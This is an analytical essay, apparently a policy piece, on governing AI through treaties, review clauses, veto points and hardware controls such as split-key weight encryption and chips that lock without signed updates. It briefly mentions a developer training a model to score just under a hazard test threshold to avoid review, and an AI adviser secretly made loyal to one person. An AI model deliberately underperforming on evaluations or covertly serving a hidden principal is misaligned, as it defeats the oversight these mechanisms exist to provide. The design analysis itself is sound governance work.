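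In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries. In August 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Under these agreements, COMSAT would manage the satellites and a committee of the members would govern the system.

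Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls, and the formula also counted long domestic ones, such as those to Hawaii. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. A limit on the votes available to new members kept its share from falling below 50.5%, so the other members could never outvote it.

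European countries could still stop the United States from acting alone. For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed 12.5% of the votes beyond its own, which it couldn't get without some support from Europe. If the members failed to agree within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so European countries could delay a launch but couldn't block it if those three sided with the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

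The interim agreements required the United States to convene talks on permanent terms, which had to, among other things, protect members' investments and give every party a say in policy. The talks opened in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise the following year, the parties agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. These "definitive agreements" capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. They also took management away from COMSAT, with a transition that lasted until 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems.

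### Why the United States gave up its majority

European governments wanted a commitment to renegotiate in return for accepting American control at the start. The United States agreed because it wanted a deal quickly. It hoped for an early success in the space race, and it wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T built its own system, which would probably have served only rich countries. New transatlantic cables might also have made satellites less profitable.

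The United States also seemed to give up little by making this promise, because everyone expected its lead to shrink and its influence to shrink with it. In the meantime, it could make the decisions it cared about most. It got the members to choose geostationary satellites. These stay above the same point on Earth and work with simpler ground stations, so they suited poorer countries. By 1969 the network covered the whole world. Renegotiating the votes in 1973 didn't undo the choice of satellites, so a temporary agreement can have lasting effects.

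The United States also depended on other countries to allow ground stations on their territory and to help reserve radio frequencies through an international body in which each country had one vote. A global system imposed on everyone would have been poor Cold War propaganda.

Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leading country will accept temporary terms when it is in a hurry, needs partners and expects its lead to shrink. It is much weaker evidence about a leader that expects to pull further ahead. Forethought's Intelsat report concedes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI grows over time. Even in the 1960s, American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Delay favored them because the old terms stayed in force while the parties negotiated new ones. Under a sunset clause, the same delay could have ended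 US control of the system.

### The deadline in a draft AGI treaty

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty that MacAskill modelled on Intelsat. The United States and eight allies would found an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, and members would need its approval to train the largest models outside it. The treaty would be interim, with definitive terms due within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner.

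Tying the deadline to AGI makes sense because AGI would change what the members need from each other. It also creates disputes over when the countdown starts. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than humans, and it refers disputed cases to an expert committee. It doesn't settle who appoints the committee. A country that benefited from the interim terms could keep insisting that AI still couldn't do a few tasks, or appoint experts who would say so.

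Five years is also not much time for negotiations. Intelsat's new terms took effect four years after the first conference. But five years may be too long for the weaker members, because a capability gap could open by then and leave them with little to offer or threaten.

The voting rules weaken the deadline further. The United States would own 52% of the organisation, and votes would be proportional to ownership. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any amendment. It might even be able to postpone the deadline alone. Companies could buy non-voting shares from the 23% that the draft sets aside for later buyers. If they bought all of these and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. MacAskill's outline prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree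 to major decisions, but he leaves that requirement out of the draft treaty. He warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong, and this omission would be easy to fix.

The draft also has no provision for failed talks. If the interim terms continue, as they did with Intelsat, the United States keeps its majority and loses nothing by stalling. If the treaty lapses, its members could train dangerous models on their own, so a dispute over votes would remove a check that all of them might still want.

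Drafters could avoid both outcomes by writing the fallback into the treaty. For example, if the members missed the deadline, the American vote share could automatically fall to 40%, while the limits on outside training stayed in force. The United States would then have a reason to negotiate on time, and no member could escape the limits by leaving the talks. The United States might refuse to sign a treaty with this clause, but the other founders would learn this before AGI existed, while the United States still needed Dutch chipmaking machines and could not easily go ahead alone.

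## Review clauses and adaptive regulation

A sunset clause pressures legislators to act because the law otherwise expires. A *review clause* requires officials to re-examine a law at set times or after set events, but the law stays in force meanwhile. If the licensing board must review its compute limit every two years and misses the date, the old limit still applies, and no company can escape it by blocking a vote. But an outdated limit can also stay in place for years, because nothing happens when officials skip the review.

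Review clauses are common in *adaptive regulation*, in which lawmakers decide in advance how a rule will be updated as evidence arrives. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this approach as the default for new technologies, because regulators start out knowing little and the technology keeps changing.

Adaptive regulation has four steps. Officials observe how a rule is working, a date or an event triggers a review, someone decides whether the rule should change, and someone with the authority makes any change. At the licensing board, staff might collect safety tests all year and begin the review each January. The members would then vote on a new limit, which would take effect once companies had had time to adjust. A failure at any step can stop the process. Good data won't help if nothing puts the limit on the board's agenda, and a review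 every January will achieve little if only parliament can change the limit and it has no time to do so.

### How the AI Act provides for its own revision

The EU's AI Act includes all four steps, but they differ between parts of the Act. This table combines the review dates in *Article 112*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's original review clause, with the Act's rules on who may change what.

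| Part of the Act | When the Commission must review it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses within eight listed areas | Every year | The Commission, by delegated act |
| Prohibited practices | Every year | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
| The eight areas themselves, transparency duties and supervision | By August 2028, then every four years | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
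| The Act as a whole | By August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Compute threshold for the most capable general-purpose models | No set date | The Commission, by delegated act |

A *delegated act* is a rule that the Commission makes under a power that legislators have lent it. Under the AI Act, either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period to six. The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. The annual reviews end when the power does, so either institution could end the yearly check on prohibited practices by opposing renewal, even though the power doesn't let the Commission change the prohibitions.

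The European Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first annual review, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) came out on 20 May 2026. Officials had questioned national governments and run a public consultation, which drew 547 responses. They had also reviewed 3,791 incidents in a database that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development compiles mostly from press coverage. Almost half of these incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. Officials examined about 30% of the incidents more closely.

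The Commission found one possible gap in the Act's prohibitions: AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It concluded that the existing bans on certain systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities didn't apply, because image generators don't manipulate the victims into doing anything harmful. It proposed no change to the list of high-risk uses. To add a use, it would have had to show that the use falls within one of the eight areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It marked several other concerns for monitoring, including therapy chatbots and AI-assisted scams.

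Many national governments had told the Commission that it was too early to change anything. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, nobody could enforce them until August 2026, and the duties for high-risk systems had not begun. The scheduled review therefore came before officials had much to observe. The evidence was also old when the Commission published it, because the incident data stopped on 31 May 2025, almost a year earlier.

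Legislators had already begun to close the gap on sexual images through a separate regulation, which they were negotiating to postpone some of the Act's duties. Bertuzzi reported in March that lawmakers and governments wanted to add explicit bans to it. Around New Year, users of the chatbot Grok had filled the social network X with sexualised images of real people, which made the problem hard to ignore. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and added two prohibitions. These apply from 2 December, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The annual review may have helped by making it harder to argue that the existing bans were enough, but the Grok scandal and the availability of a bill already under negotiation probably did more.

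### The compute threshold and the phrase "when necessary"

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission change that threshold, and requires it to do so "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the number dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

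It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross it with models that are far from the most capable. But better training methods let a developer match an older model's abilities with less computing and stay below the threshold. One fixed number can therefore be too strict for some models and too lenient for others. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

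"When necessary" is also a weak trigger, as an older dispute over chemicals suggests. A 2012 EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison, required the Commission to adopt a delegated act before 13 December 2013 setting criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and Sweden sued. In December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, and the Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. Sweden won because the law contained a date. A government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to persuade the judges that an update had become necessary, and that is the question on which they would be most inclined to defer to the Commission.

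### Schrepel's study of eight EU laws

Schrepel thinks nobody can write a lasting rule for AI. In a 2026 study, he examined how well eight digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024 provide for change. They include the AI Act, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the Chips Act on semiconductors. He assessed each law against fourteen criteria, which roughly follow the steps of adaptive regulation. Some concern observation, such as whether regulators must collect data and whether computers can process it. Others cover what triggers a review, whether it is mandatory, which parts of the law can change and by what procedure. The rest concern who is involved, such as whether any body is responsible for proposing changes and whether anyone must consult the public.

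Nearly all of the eight EU laws require reviews, typically every three to five years, but they do much less to connect those reviews with evidence. Only the Chips Act and the AI Act define indicators to guide revision, and only the Digital Services Act gives regulators close to real-time data. The Commission is the only body that can formally start a revision of any of the eight laws. Schrepel calls this a bottleneck, because one institution has to notice the problem, understand it and act on it. The AI Act is better set up for learning than the others because its AI Board, made up of national representatives, can recommend changes to both the prohibitions and the high-risk list.

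A study of this kind depends on how the researcher interprets each clause. Schrepel credits the AI Act with clear indicators, but Article 112 only tells the Commission to pay "specific attention" to matters such as fines and the resources of national authorities. It sets no numerical threshold that would require a change. He also criticises the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act because their review clauses don't empower the Commission to propose amendments. This matters little, since the EU treaties already let the Commission propose amendments to any EU law. On monitoring, he writes in one passage that the vast majority of the laws require regulators to monitor their effects, and in another that most lack systematic duties to collect data. Either statement is defensible, depending on how much monitoring counts as enough.

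The text of a law doesn't show what officials will do. The AI Act requires annual reviews, but the first one was nine months late. Officials can also struggle to gather usable evidence. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI Act creates many bodies to pass evidence up to the Commission but no clear technical basis for doing so. If every developer tests its hiring software in its own way, officials can't combine the results to learn whether hiring software in general is getting safer. The paper proposes shared test environments that would produce comparable results.

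Schrepel draws four design principles from his study. The first is his earlier proposal for modular law, in which legislators keep control of essential rules while officials update technical ones quickly. Second, he wants companies to report to regulators in machine-readable formats, in real time where possible. The third principle would end the Commission's monopoly on triggering reviews, for example by letting governments that represent 35% of the EU's population demand one. Some reviews would start automatically when an indicator passed a set level, and regulators would then have to propose a change or explain why not. Fourth, each law would have an expert body that keeps a public record of every change and the reasons for it. A coordinating board would check every three years whether the laws still fit together.

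The duty to explain inaction is a good candidate for entrenchment because its drafters need to know almost nothing about AI, and it produces a written reason that outsiders can challenge. Automatic indicators require more knowledge, because someone has to choose what to count and where to set the threshold. They also favour whatever leaves a record. Schrepel admits that regulators can't observe the companies that nobody founded because of a rule, and the same problem affects the rare disasters that an AI law might exist to prevent. Companies can report their compliance costs every quarter, but a coup that hasn't happened produces no data, so a system that relies on indicators could loosen a good safeguard because it seemed to do nothing.

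### Five-yearly reviews of American air-quality standards

American air-quality law provides a much longer record of how officials treat a duty to review. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common pollutants. In 1977 Congress also required the agency to review each limit, and the science behind it, by the end of 1980 and every five years after. An independent committee of scientists advises the agency. This table shows when the EPA made its final decisions on two of the most harmful pollutants.

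| Pollutant | Years of final decisions | Years between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14, 4, 11, 7, 5 |
| Particles (soot, dust and smoke) | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 10, 9, 6, 8, 4 |

Seven of the ten gaps are longer than five years, and the most recent decision on particles reconsidered the one before it. The EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it for 30 years, although researchers kept finding harm to children at lower levels of exposure.

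Reviews are slow partly because they are thorough. Staff summarise thousands of studies, the committee criticises drafts, and the public comments on a proposal. But an agency also has little reason to hurry towards a decision that will anger either industry or health groups, and EPA staff don't lose their jobs for missing the deadline.

Lawsuits usually ended the delay. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue the EPA when it fails to carry out a mandatory duty. The American Lung Association won a court order in 1994 that led to the first limits on fine particles three years later. A Missouri environmental group sued over lead in 2004, and a judge gave the EPA until 2008 to finish its review. The agency then cut the lead limit to a tenth of its old level.

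In 1989 a federal appeals court held that the EPA had to decide formally whether to revise its limits on sulphur dioxide, but that judges could not dictate the decision. In 1996 the EPA decided against a stricter limit. Another court found the agency's reasons inadequate in 1998, and the EPA adopted a new one-hour limit in 2010, more than twenty years after the first ruling.

Review clauses worked better here than the missed deadlines suggest. The old limits kept protecting people during the delays, which a sunset clause would not have ensured. The fixed date also gave outsiders a deadline to enforce. But enforcement required organisations that could pay lawyers, courts willing to rule against the government, and an agency that obeyed the rulings. Without all three, the people an AI review clause is meant to restrain might ignore it.

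Officials can also meet a deadline by doing worse work. In 2018 the EPA, wanting to finish its reviews of ozone and particles by the end of 2020, dismissed a panel of specialists who had been helping its scientific committee with particles. The committee later asked for such expertise to return. The agency left both limits unchanged in December 2020. A new administration then dismissed the whole committee and reappointed only two of its members. It also reopened the review of particles and lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. In January 2025 the next administration dismissed the committee's members again. The five-year rule stayed in force throughout, but the people who supplied the evidence changed with the government. A review clause cannot guarantee an honest answer without secure tenure for the reviewers.

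### Treaties that change quickly

A single agency can be slow to update its rules even when it needs no one else's consent. Countries have updated some treaties with nearly 200 parties faster, because the drafters decided in advance which changes could skip ratification, the step in which each country formally accepts a new obligation.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years. The parties can then *adjust* the cuts for any chemical the treaty already covers. A proposed adjustment must reach them at least six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus, and if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice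 goes out.

The original treaty would only have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In June 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. The 1990 adjustment took effect in just over eight months. Adding a new chemical to the treaty is harder, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. One adopted at the June 1990 meeting took 25 months to come into force.

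Shipping law uses a different shortcut called *tacit acceptance*, which treats silence as consent. Governments amended the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but each amendment needed formal acceptance from two-thirds of them, and none had taken effect by 1974. That year they wrote a new convention that introduced tacit acceptance. Two-thirds of the governments voting can adopt a change to most of the technical rules. The change counts as accepted, normally after one to two years, unless the objectors make up more than a third of the parties or hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months later. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to require security plans for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, which took effect in July 2004.

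| Procedure | Vote | Time from decision to effect | Who can stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act under the AI Act | The Commission decides, but Parliament or Council can block | Usually three to six months, plus any transition period | Nobody the Act covers |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of developed and developing countries | Six months after official notice | No party, unless it leaves the treaty |
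| Safety-at-sea amendment | Two-thirds of governments voting | Normally at least 18 months | A government that objects in time |

Drafters of an AI treaty could use either shortcut to change the compute limit. Tacit acceptance would be easier to negotiate, but it doesn't bind a government that objects to the new rule. Such objections matter less in shipping, where a country that rejects a safety rule may find its ships unwelcome in other countries' ports. A country that is home to a leading AI company could object to a tighter limit and keep training models in its own data centres. The Montreal procedure binds objecting governments too, so a country that is far ahead in AI would be less willing to accept it.

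The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that no voting rule can provide. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they were developing substitutes to sell instead. The parties mostly used adjustments to tighten the rules, because the evidence of damage grew stronger and compliance was cheaper than many had feared. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model, and the same quick procedure could loosen a limit as easily as tighten it.

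### Review intervals and the pace of AI

If some measure of AI capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubled every four months, it would grow 8-fold (three doublings) between annual reviews. It would grow 4,096-fold (12 doublings) over the four years between the AI Act's broader reviews, and almost 33,000-fold (15 doublings) over the EPA's five-year interval.

These figures are extrapolations, not forecasts. Growth could slow for lack of chips, electricity or ideas, or it could speed up. A model that handles tasks 4,000 times as long also isn't 4,000 times as dangerous. But even if task length doubled only once a year, it would grow 16-fold in four years, and regulators would be judging systems unlike the ones they had in mind when they wrote the rules.

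A four-year interval may still suit some of what the AI Act reviews, such as whether national authorities have enough staff or whether the EU needs a separate AI agency, because those questions don't depend much on the latest model. The interval is far too long for deciding which models are dangerous. For that purpose, even the annual review is slower than its name implies. The new bans on sexual images apply eighteen months after the last incident the Commission counted, and at the assumed rate capability would grow about 23-fold in that time. Reviewing the rules twice a year would not help much if officials still took a year to publish each review.

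Constant revision also has drawbacks. Schrepel warns that constantly changing rules would undermine business planning, but he thinks a law can avoid this if companies know in advance when and how it may change. A small staff can also do only so many reviews properly.

Lawmakers can avoid some reviews by writing a formula instead of a number, as they do when they tie pensions to inflation. The AI Act's extra duties could apply to any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest known model. If the largest took 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶, and it would rise automatically as the largest models grew. This would keep regulators focused on the most capable systems, but it would release an older model from the duties whenever someone built a big enough new one, even if the older model could still help a criminal make a weapon. Regulators would therefore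 still need reviews to check whether the updated threshold serves the rule's purpose.

### Reviews that begin with an event

An *event trigger* starts a review whenever a specified event occurs, such as a serious accident, a test result or a request from enough governments. The AI Act already has a limited version, in which a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission about a particular model. If AI progress is uneven, event triggers make better use of officials' time than scheduled reviews, because officials can leave a rule alone for two quiet years and then review it twice in one month.

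Someone has to notice the event, however, and the company under review will often know first. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* warns that people react to regulation, for example by circumventing it. If a score of 80% on a hacking test triggers a review, a company could postpone the test or train its model to score 79%. Independent testers with a legal right of access would make this harder. An accident is more difficult to hide, but if the harm is irreversible, a review triggered by the accident comes too late to prevent it. Drafters can reduce these problems by requiring a review on a set date or after a set event, whichever comes first.

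In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a note published by Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill proposes a much larger event trigger, the start of an intelligence explosion. By this he means a period in which AI speeds up technological progress so much that governments face many new problems within a few years or even months. He would have experts define its starting point in advance. Technical benchmarks, investment in AI and economic statistics would serve as guidelines, and a panel of leading experts would make the final judgement.

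The United States would promise to pause developing the most advanced AI for one month once the panel declared that the threshold had been crossed. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on matters that current law barely covers. These might include limits on further AI development, ownership of resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and ways to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't try to steal the leading models. MacAskill expects the United States would still make the final decisions.

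The threshold for calling the convention has to fall within a narrow window. It should come before one country has become far more powerful than the rest, while others can still threaten, for instance, to withhold essential equipment. It should also come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and for AI systems to help with the drafting.

The plan fits premise 3 well, because its drafters would decide when to stop and who should meet, and would leave the content of the treaties to people who know more. MacAskill says the most compelling alternative is to write substantive rules on all these subjects now, but he thinks this would give up the better information and AI assistance available later. He also expects the prospect of a convention to make people prepare proposals in advance.

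The plan's weakest point is the leading country's incentive to take part. MacAskill argues that the United States would lose little by pausing for a month if it was more than a month ahead, and that the pause would make theft, sabotage or a military attack by worried rivals less likely. That is plausible if the lead is large. If the lead was only a few weeks, a rival could overtake the United States during the pause, and MacAskill concedes that the plan might fail in that case.

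One month is also very little time. Delegates took two months to finish the United Nations Charter in 1945, although the great powers had drafted much of it the year before. Negotiators took more than two years to agree on permanent terms for Intelsat, the satellite organization. MacAskill suggests that the convention could be extended, but his sketch leaves open what happens if the delegates can't agree on either the treaties or an extension. If development then resumes, the leading country has little reason to compromise, but if the pause continues until everyone signs, a country that is behind can hold the leader back by refusing to sign. Drafters could instead prepare a few provisional rules, such as outside inspection of the largest training runs, that would take effect if the talks failed and last until the parties replaced them.

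The panel could also be wrong. A reader who commented on the note imagined two ways this could happen. The panel might declare an intelligence explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress wasn't exploding. Or the explosion might never come, and governments that were waiting for it might neglect the dangers that build up through gradual progress. Suppose the panel meets monthly and has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm each time. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. A false alarm would delay development by a month, and it might use up the only pause that governments were willing to grant. If the panel demands stronger evidence, it will raise fewer false alarms but also recognise a real explosion later, and at the assumed pace AI capability would double with every four months of delay.

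A backstop date would deal with the opposite error. Governments could agree to hold the convention when the panel declares the threshold crossed, or in 2035 if it hasn't done so by then. They would have to discuss the slower dangers even if the explosion never came, and nobody could postpone the meeting forever by disputing the benchmarks.

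## Veto points

A *veto point* is a person or body that must consent before a decision can take effect. Suppose the convention that MacAskill proposes kept AI development paused until every delegation had signed its treaties. Each delegation would then be a veto point, and one refusal would both block the new treaties and keep the most advanced AI projects idle.

Drafters can grant a veto over changing the rules without granting a veto over using a power, and vice versa. A veto over changing the rules keeps the existing ones in place, whatever they are. On the five-member licensing board, any two members can block a change to the compute limit, which leaves companies under the old limit. With a veto over using a power, someone can stop a specific action. For example, if a data centre needs an independent inspector's signature to start a very large training run and she refuses to sign, the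 run doesn't happen.

Lawmakers can easily grant the wrong kind of veto. Suppose the law lets a president command any number of military AI systems without anyone's consent. A committee that could veto only changes to that law could block attempts to restrict him, but not his use of the systems. To restrain him, the committee would need a veto over his orders. Once it had that, a veto over rule changes would also be useful, because the committee could stop a majority friendly to the president from abolishing the veto over orders.

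### Why more vetoes make change harder

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for anyone who must agree before a change can happen. He argues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) that policies become harder to change as veto players increase in number and their preferences move further apart.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 20 units of computing power, and every government on its council has a veto. Each government has an ideal limit and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Government A's ideal is 40, so it would accept any new limit between 20 and 60. Government B's ideal is 60, so it would accept anything between 20 and 100. Together they could agree on any limit between 20 and 60. The table shows what happens if one more government joins them.

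| Ideal limit of the third government | New limits that all three would accept |
|---|---|
| 50 | Between 20 and 60 |
| 25 | Between 20 and 30 |
| 10 | None |

The government with an ideal of 50 makes no difference, because its position lies between those of A and B. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". An AI treaty with nine vetoes could therefore be as easy to change as one with two, if the other seven governments always took positions between those of the first two. A single government with very different interests could prevent any change to the treaty.

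The right to draft proposals matters too. If only A and B have vetoes and B can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, B will propose a limit just under 60, which A barely prefers to the old one. If A drafts the offer, the limit will be 40. Expert staff who write the technical proposals for an AI treaty could therefore have a lot of influence even without a vote.

Tsebelis offers the European Union as an example. In practice, each national government could block European laws until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Governments then passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years. This fits the theory, but the governments that gave up their vetoes also wanted a single market, so the new voting rule was not the only cause.

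The American evidence fits Tsebelis's theory less well. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when the two parties divided control of the government as when one party controlled all of it. Tsebelis replies that a minority in the Senate can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, so major laws usually need votes from both parties, whoever is president. This explanation is plausible, but it shows that an observer can easily miss the veto that matters. The designers of a new AI institution would have to find that veto before seeing the institution work.

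Tsebelis takes no general position on whether policies should be hard to change. He points out that whether people want stability depends on whether they like the existing policy. This means that nobody can judge a veto over changes to AI governance rules without first judging the rules it would protect.

### Votes, keys and switches in an AGI project

MacAskill's proposed "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published, uses both kinds of veto. It would give the United States 52% of the vote, give the eight other founding members 15% between them, and reserve 10% for countries that had agreed not to train frontier models on their own. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

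Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). These decisions include what goals and loyalties to build into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model). The United States could block any of them with its 52%. Any four of the other founders could also do so, although four average ones would together own only about 7.5% of the project.

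Ownership is therefore a poor guide to power. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund, examines how the required majority affects the gap between a country's voting share and its real power. In MacAskill's plan, the United States has 52% of the votes, which gives it complete control under a simple majority. Under the plan's rule for major decisions, it has a veto but needs the support of five other founders to act.

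The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes enforcement of the project's own agreements. If the United States broke an agreement, it could therefore use its 52% of the vote to block the response. Drafters could prevent this by excluding the accused member from the vote.

In addition to votes, MacAskill proposes measures to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. He would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders.

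Splitting a key this way is an established technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest case, two holders must cooperate to recover the key. The key is a number, the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of the nine holders receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height. To require six holders, the project would replace the line with a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. Any six founders could then recover the key, but five would learn nothing about it.

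This protects weights in storage, but computers have to decrypt them to run the model, and half of those computers would be in the United States. Once six founders had unlocked a model for everyday use, an American government that seized the machines might be able to copy it. Chips that decrypt the weights only inside a sealed part of the processor would make copying harder.

The shutdown switches would apply after the founders unlock a model. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one leader could use them alone. If so, and if each of nine leaders had an independent 5% chance per year of shutting the project down for a bad reason, the chance of at least one such shutdown each year would be 37%. That risk could still be worth accepting, because the project can restart after a mistaken shutdown, but the founders may be unable to undo a seizure of power.

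### Vetoes on paper and vetoes in hardware

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides international AI agreements into the rules, the institution that enforces them, and the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. The vote of six founders is a rule, so if the United States deployed a model with the support of only five, it would break the rule but the model would still run. The split key is a technical mechanism, and the United States could not run the model if it held only five parts of the key and had no other copy of the weights.

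A written veto works when the person it restrains obeys it or fears what others will do if she doesn't. A physical veto can work without her cooperation, but a switch that sends a "stop" signal is useless once someone cuts the cable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a chip that slows down or stops working unless it keeps receiving approval. With that design, cutting the cable would slow or stop the chip.

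A more fine-grained version would require approval for each computing job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that run only the jobs an outside verifier has signed. It rates the idea as moderately feasible and puts it two to five years away. One difficulty is that the verifier might need to see much of a company's secret code to know what it was approving.

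*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can enforce rules on it. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set those rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie work out how states might share this power. In their basic design, every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign each update to the rules, so any of them can veto a change.

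Each update also expires, for example after three months, and the chips lock if their owners haven't installed a new one. A state with a veto over the rules could therefore shut down everyone's AI by refusing to sign the next update, and demand concessions for its signature. If it had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, it could disable its rivals' chips and keep running its own. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the states, such as a majority, extend the current rules when the states can't all agree on new ones.

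Another option is to leave the veto in place, since a technology that might threaten everyone's survival arguably needs everyone's consent. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips for AI research, because hospitals and power companies could then keep using existing AI systems during a dispute.

The states would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 sabotaged devices, testers would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of examining at least one. Rival blocs could also each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly take control without the other's help.

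### Four leaders with a veto each

MacAskill expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, partly because few democratic leaders want to become dictators. Suppose four leaders must all agree before a project can use its AI against their political opponents, and there is a 20% chance that each is willing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four are willing is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

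Leaders' decisions are rarely independent, though. A war scare could make all four willing at once, and so could a shared AI adviser that someone had secretly made loyal to himself. If there is a 5% chance of a common cause like this, the chance that all four are willing rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5%, nearly all of it from the common cause.

The same four vetoes can stop a change that everyone needs. If each of the four leaders independently has a 20% chance of blocking a necessary correction, the correction passes with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The table repeats these calculations for other numbers of leaders.

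| Leaders who must all agree | All willing to abuse power, if independent | All willing, with a 5% chance of a common cause | Needed correction passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 80% |
| 2 | 4% | 9% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% | 41% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 5.0% | 13% |

Requiring nine leaders to approve a change instead of four hardly reduces the risk of abuse when the same cause could lead all of them to approve it, but it cuts the chance of a correction by two-thirds. Making the four leaders less alike would be more useful. For instance, they could rely on AI advisers from different developers.

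The figures for corrections may be too pessimistic. Leaders who see the same convincing evidence tend to support a correction together, which makes it more likely to pass. But they may also have a shared reason to reject it, such as the cost to their economies.

The four leaders could require unanimity to use the AI against anyone but let any three of them correct the project's other rules. If the leaders decide independently, a needed correction would then pass 82% of the time. The unanimity requirement would need protection from this easier procedure, because if three leaders could abolish it, those three could then abuse the AI. The chance that at least three leaders are willing to do so is 2.7%, about 17 times the 0.16% chance that all four are willing.

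### How a rule can lose its effect without changing

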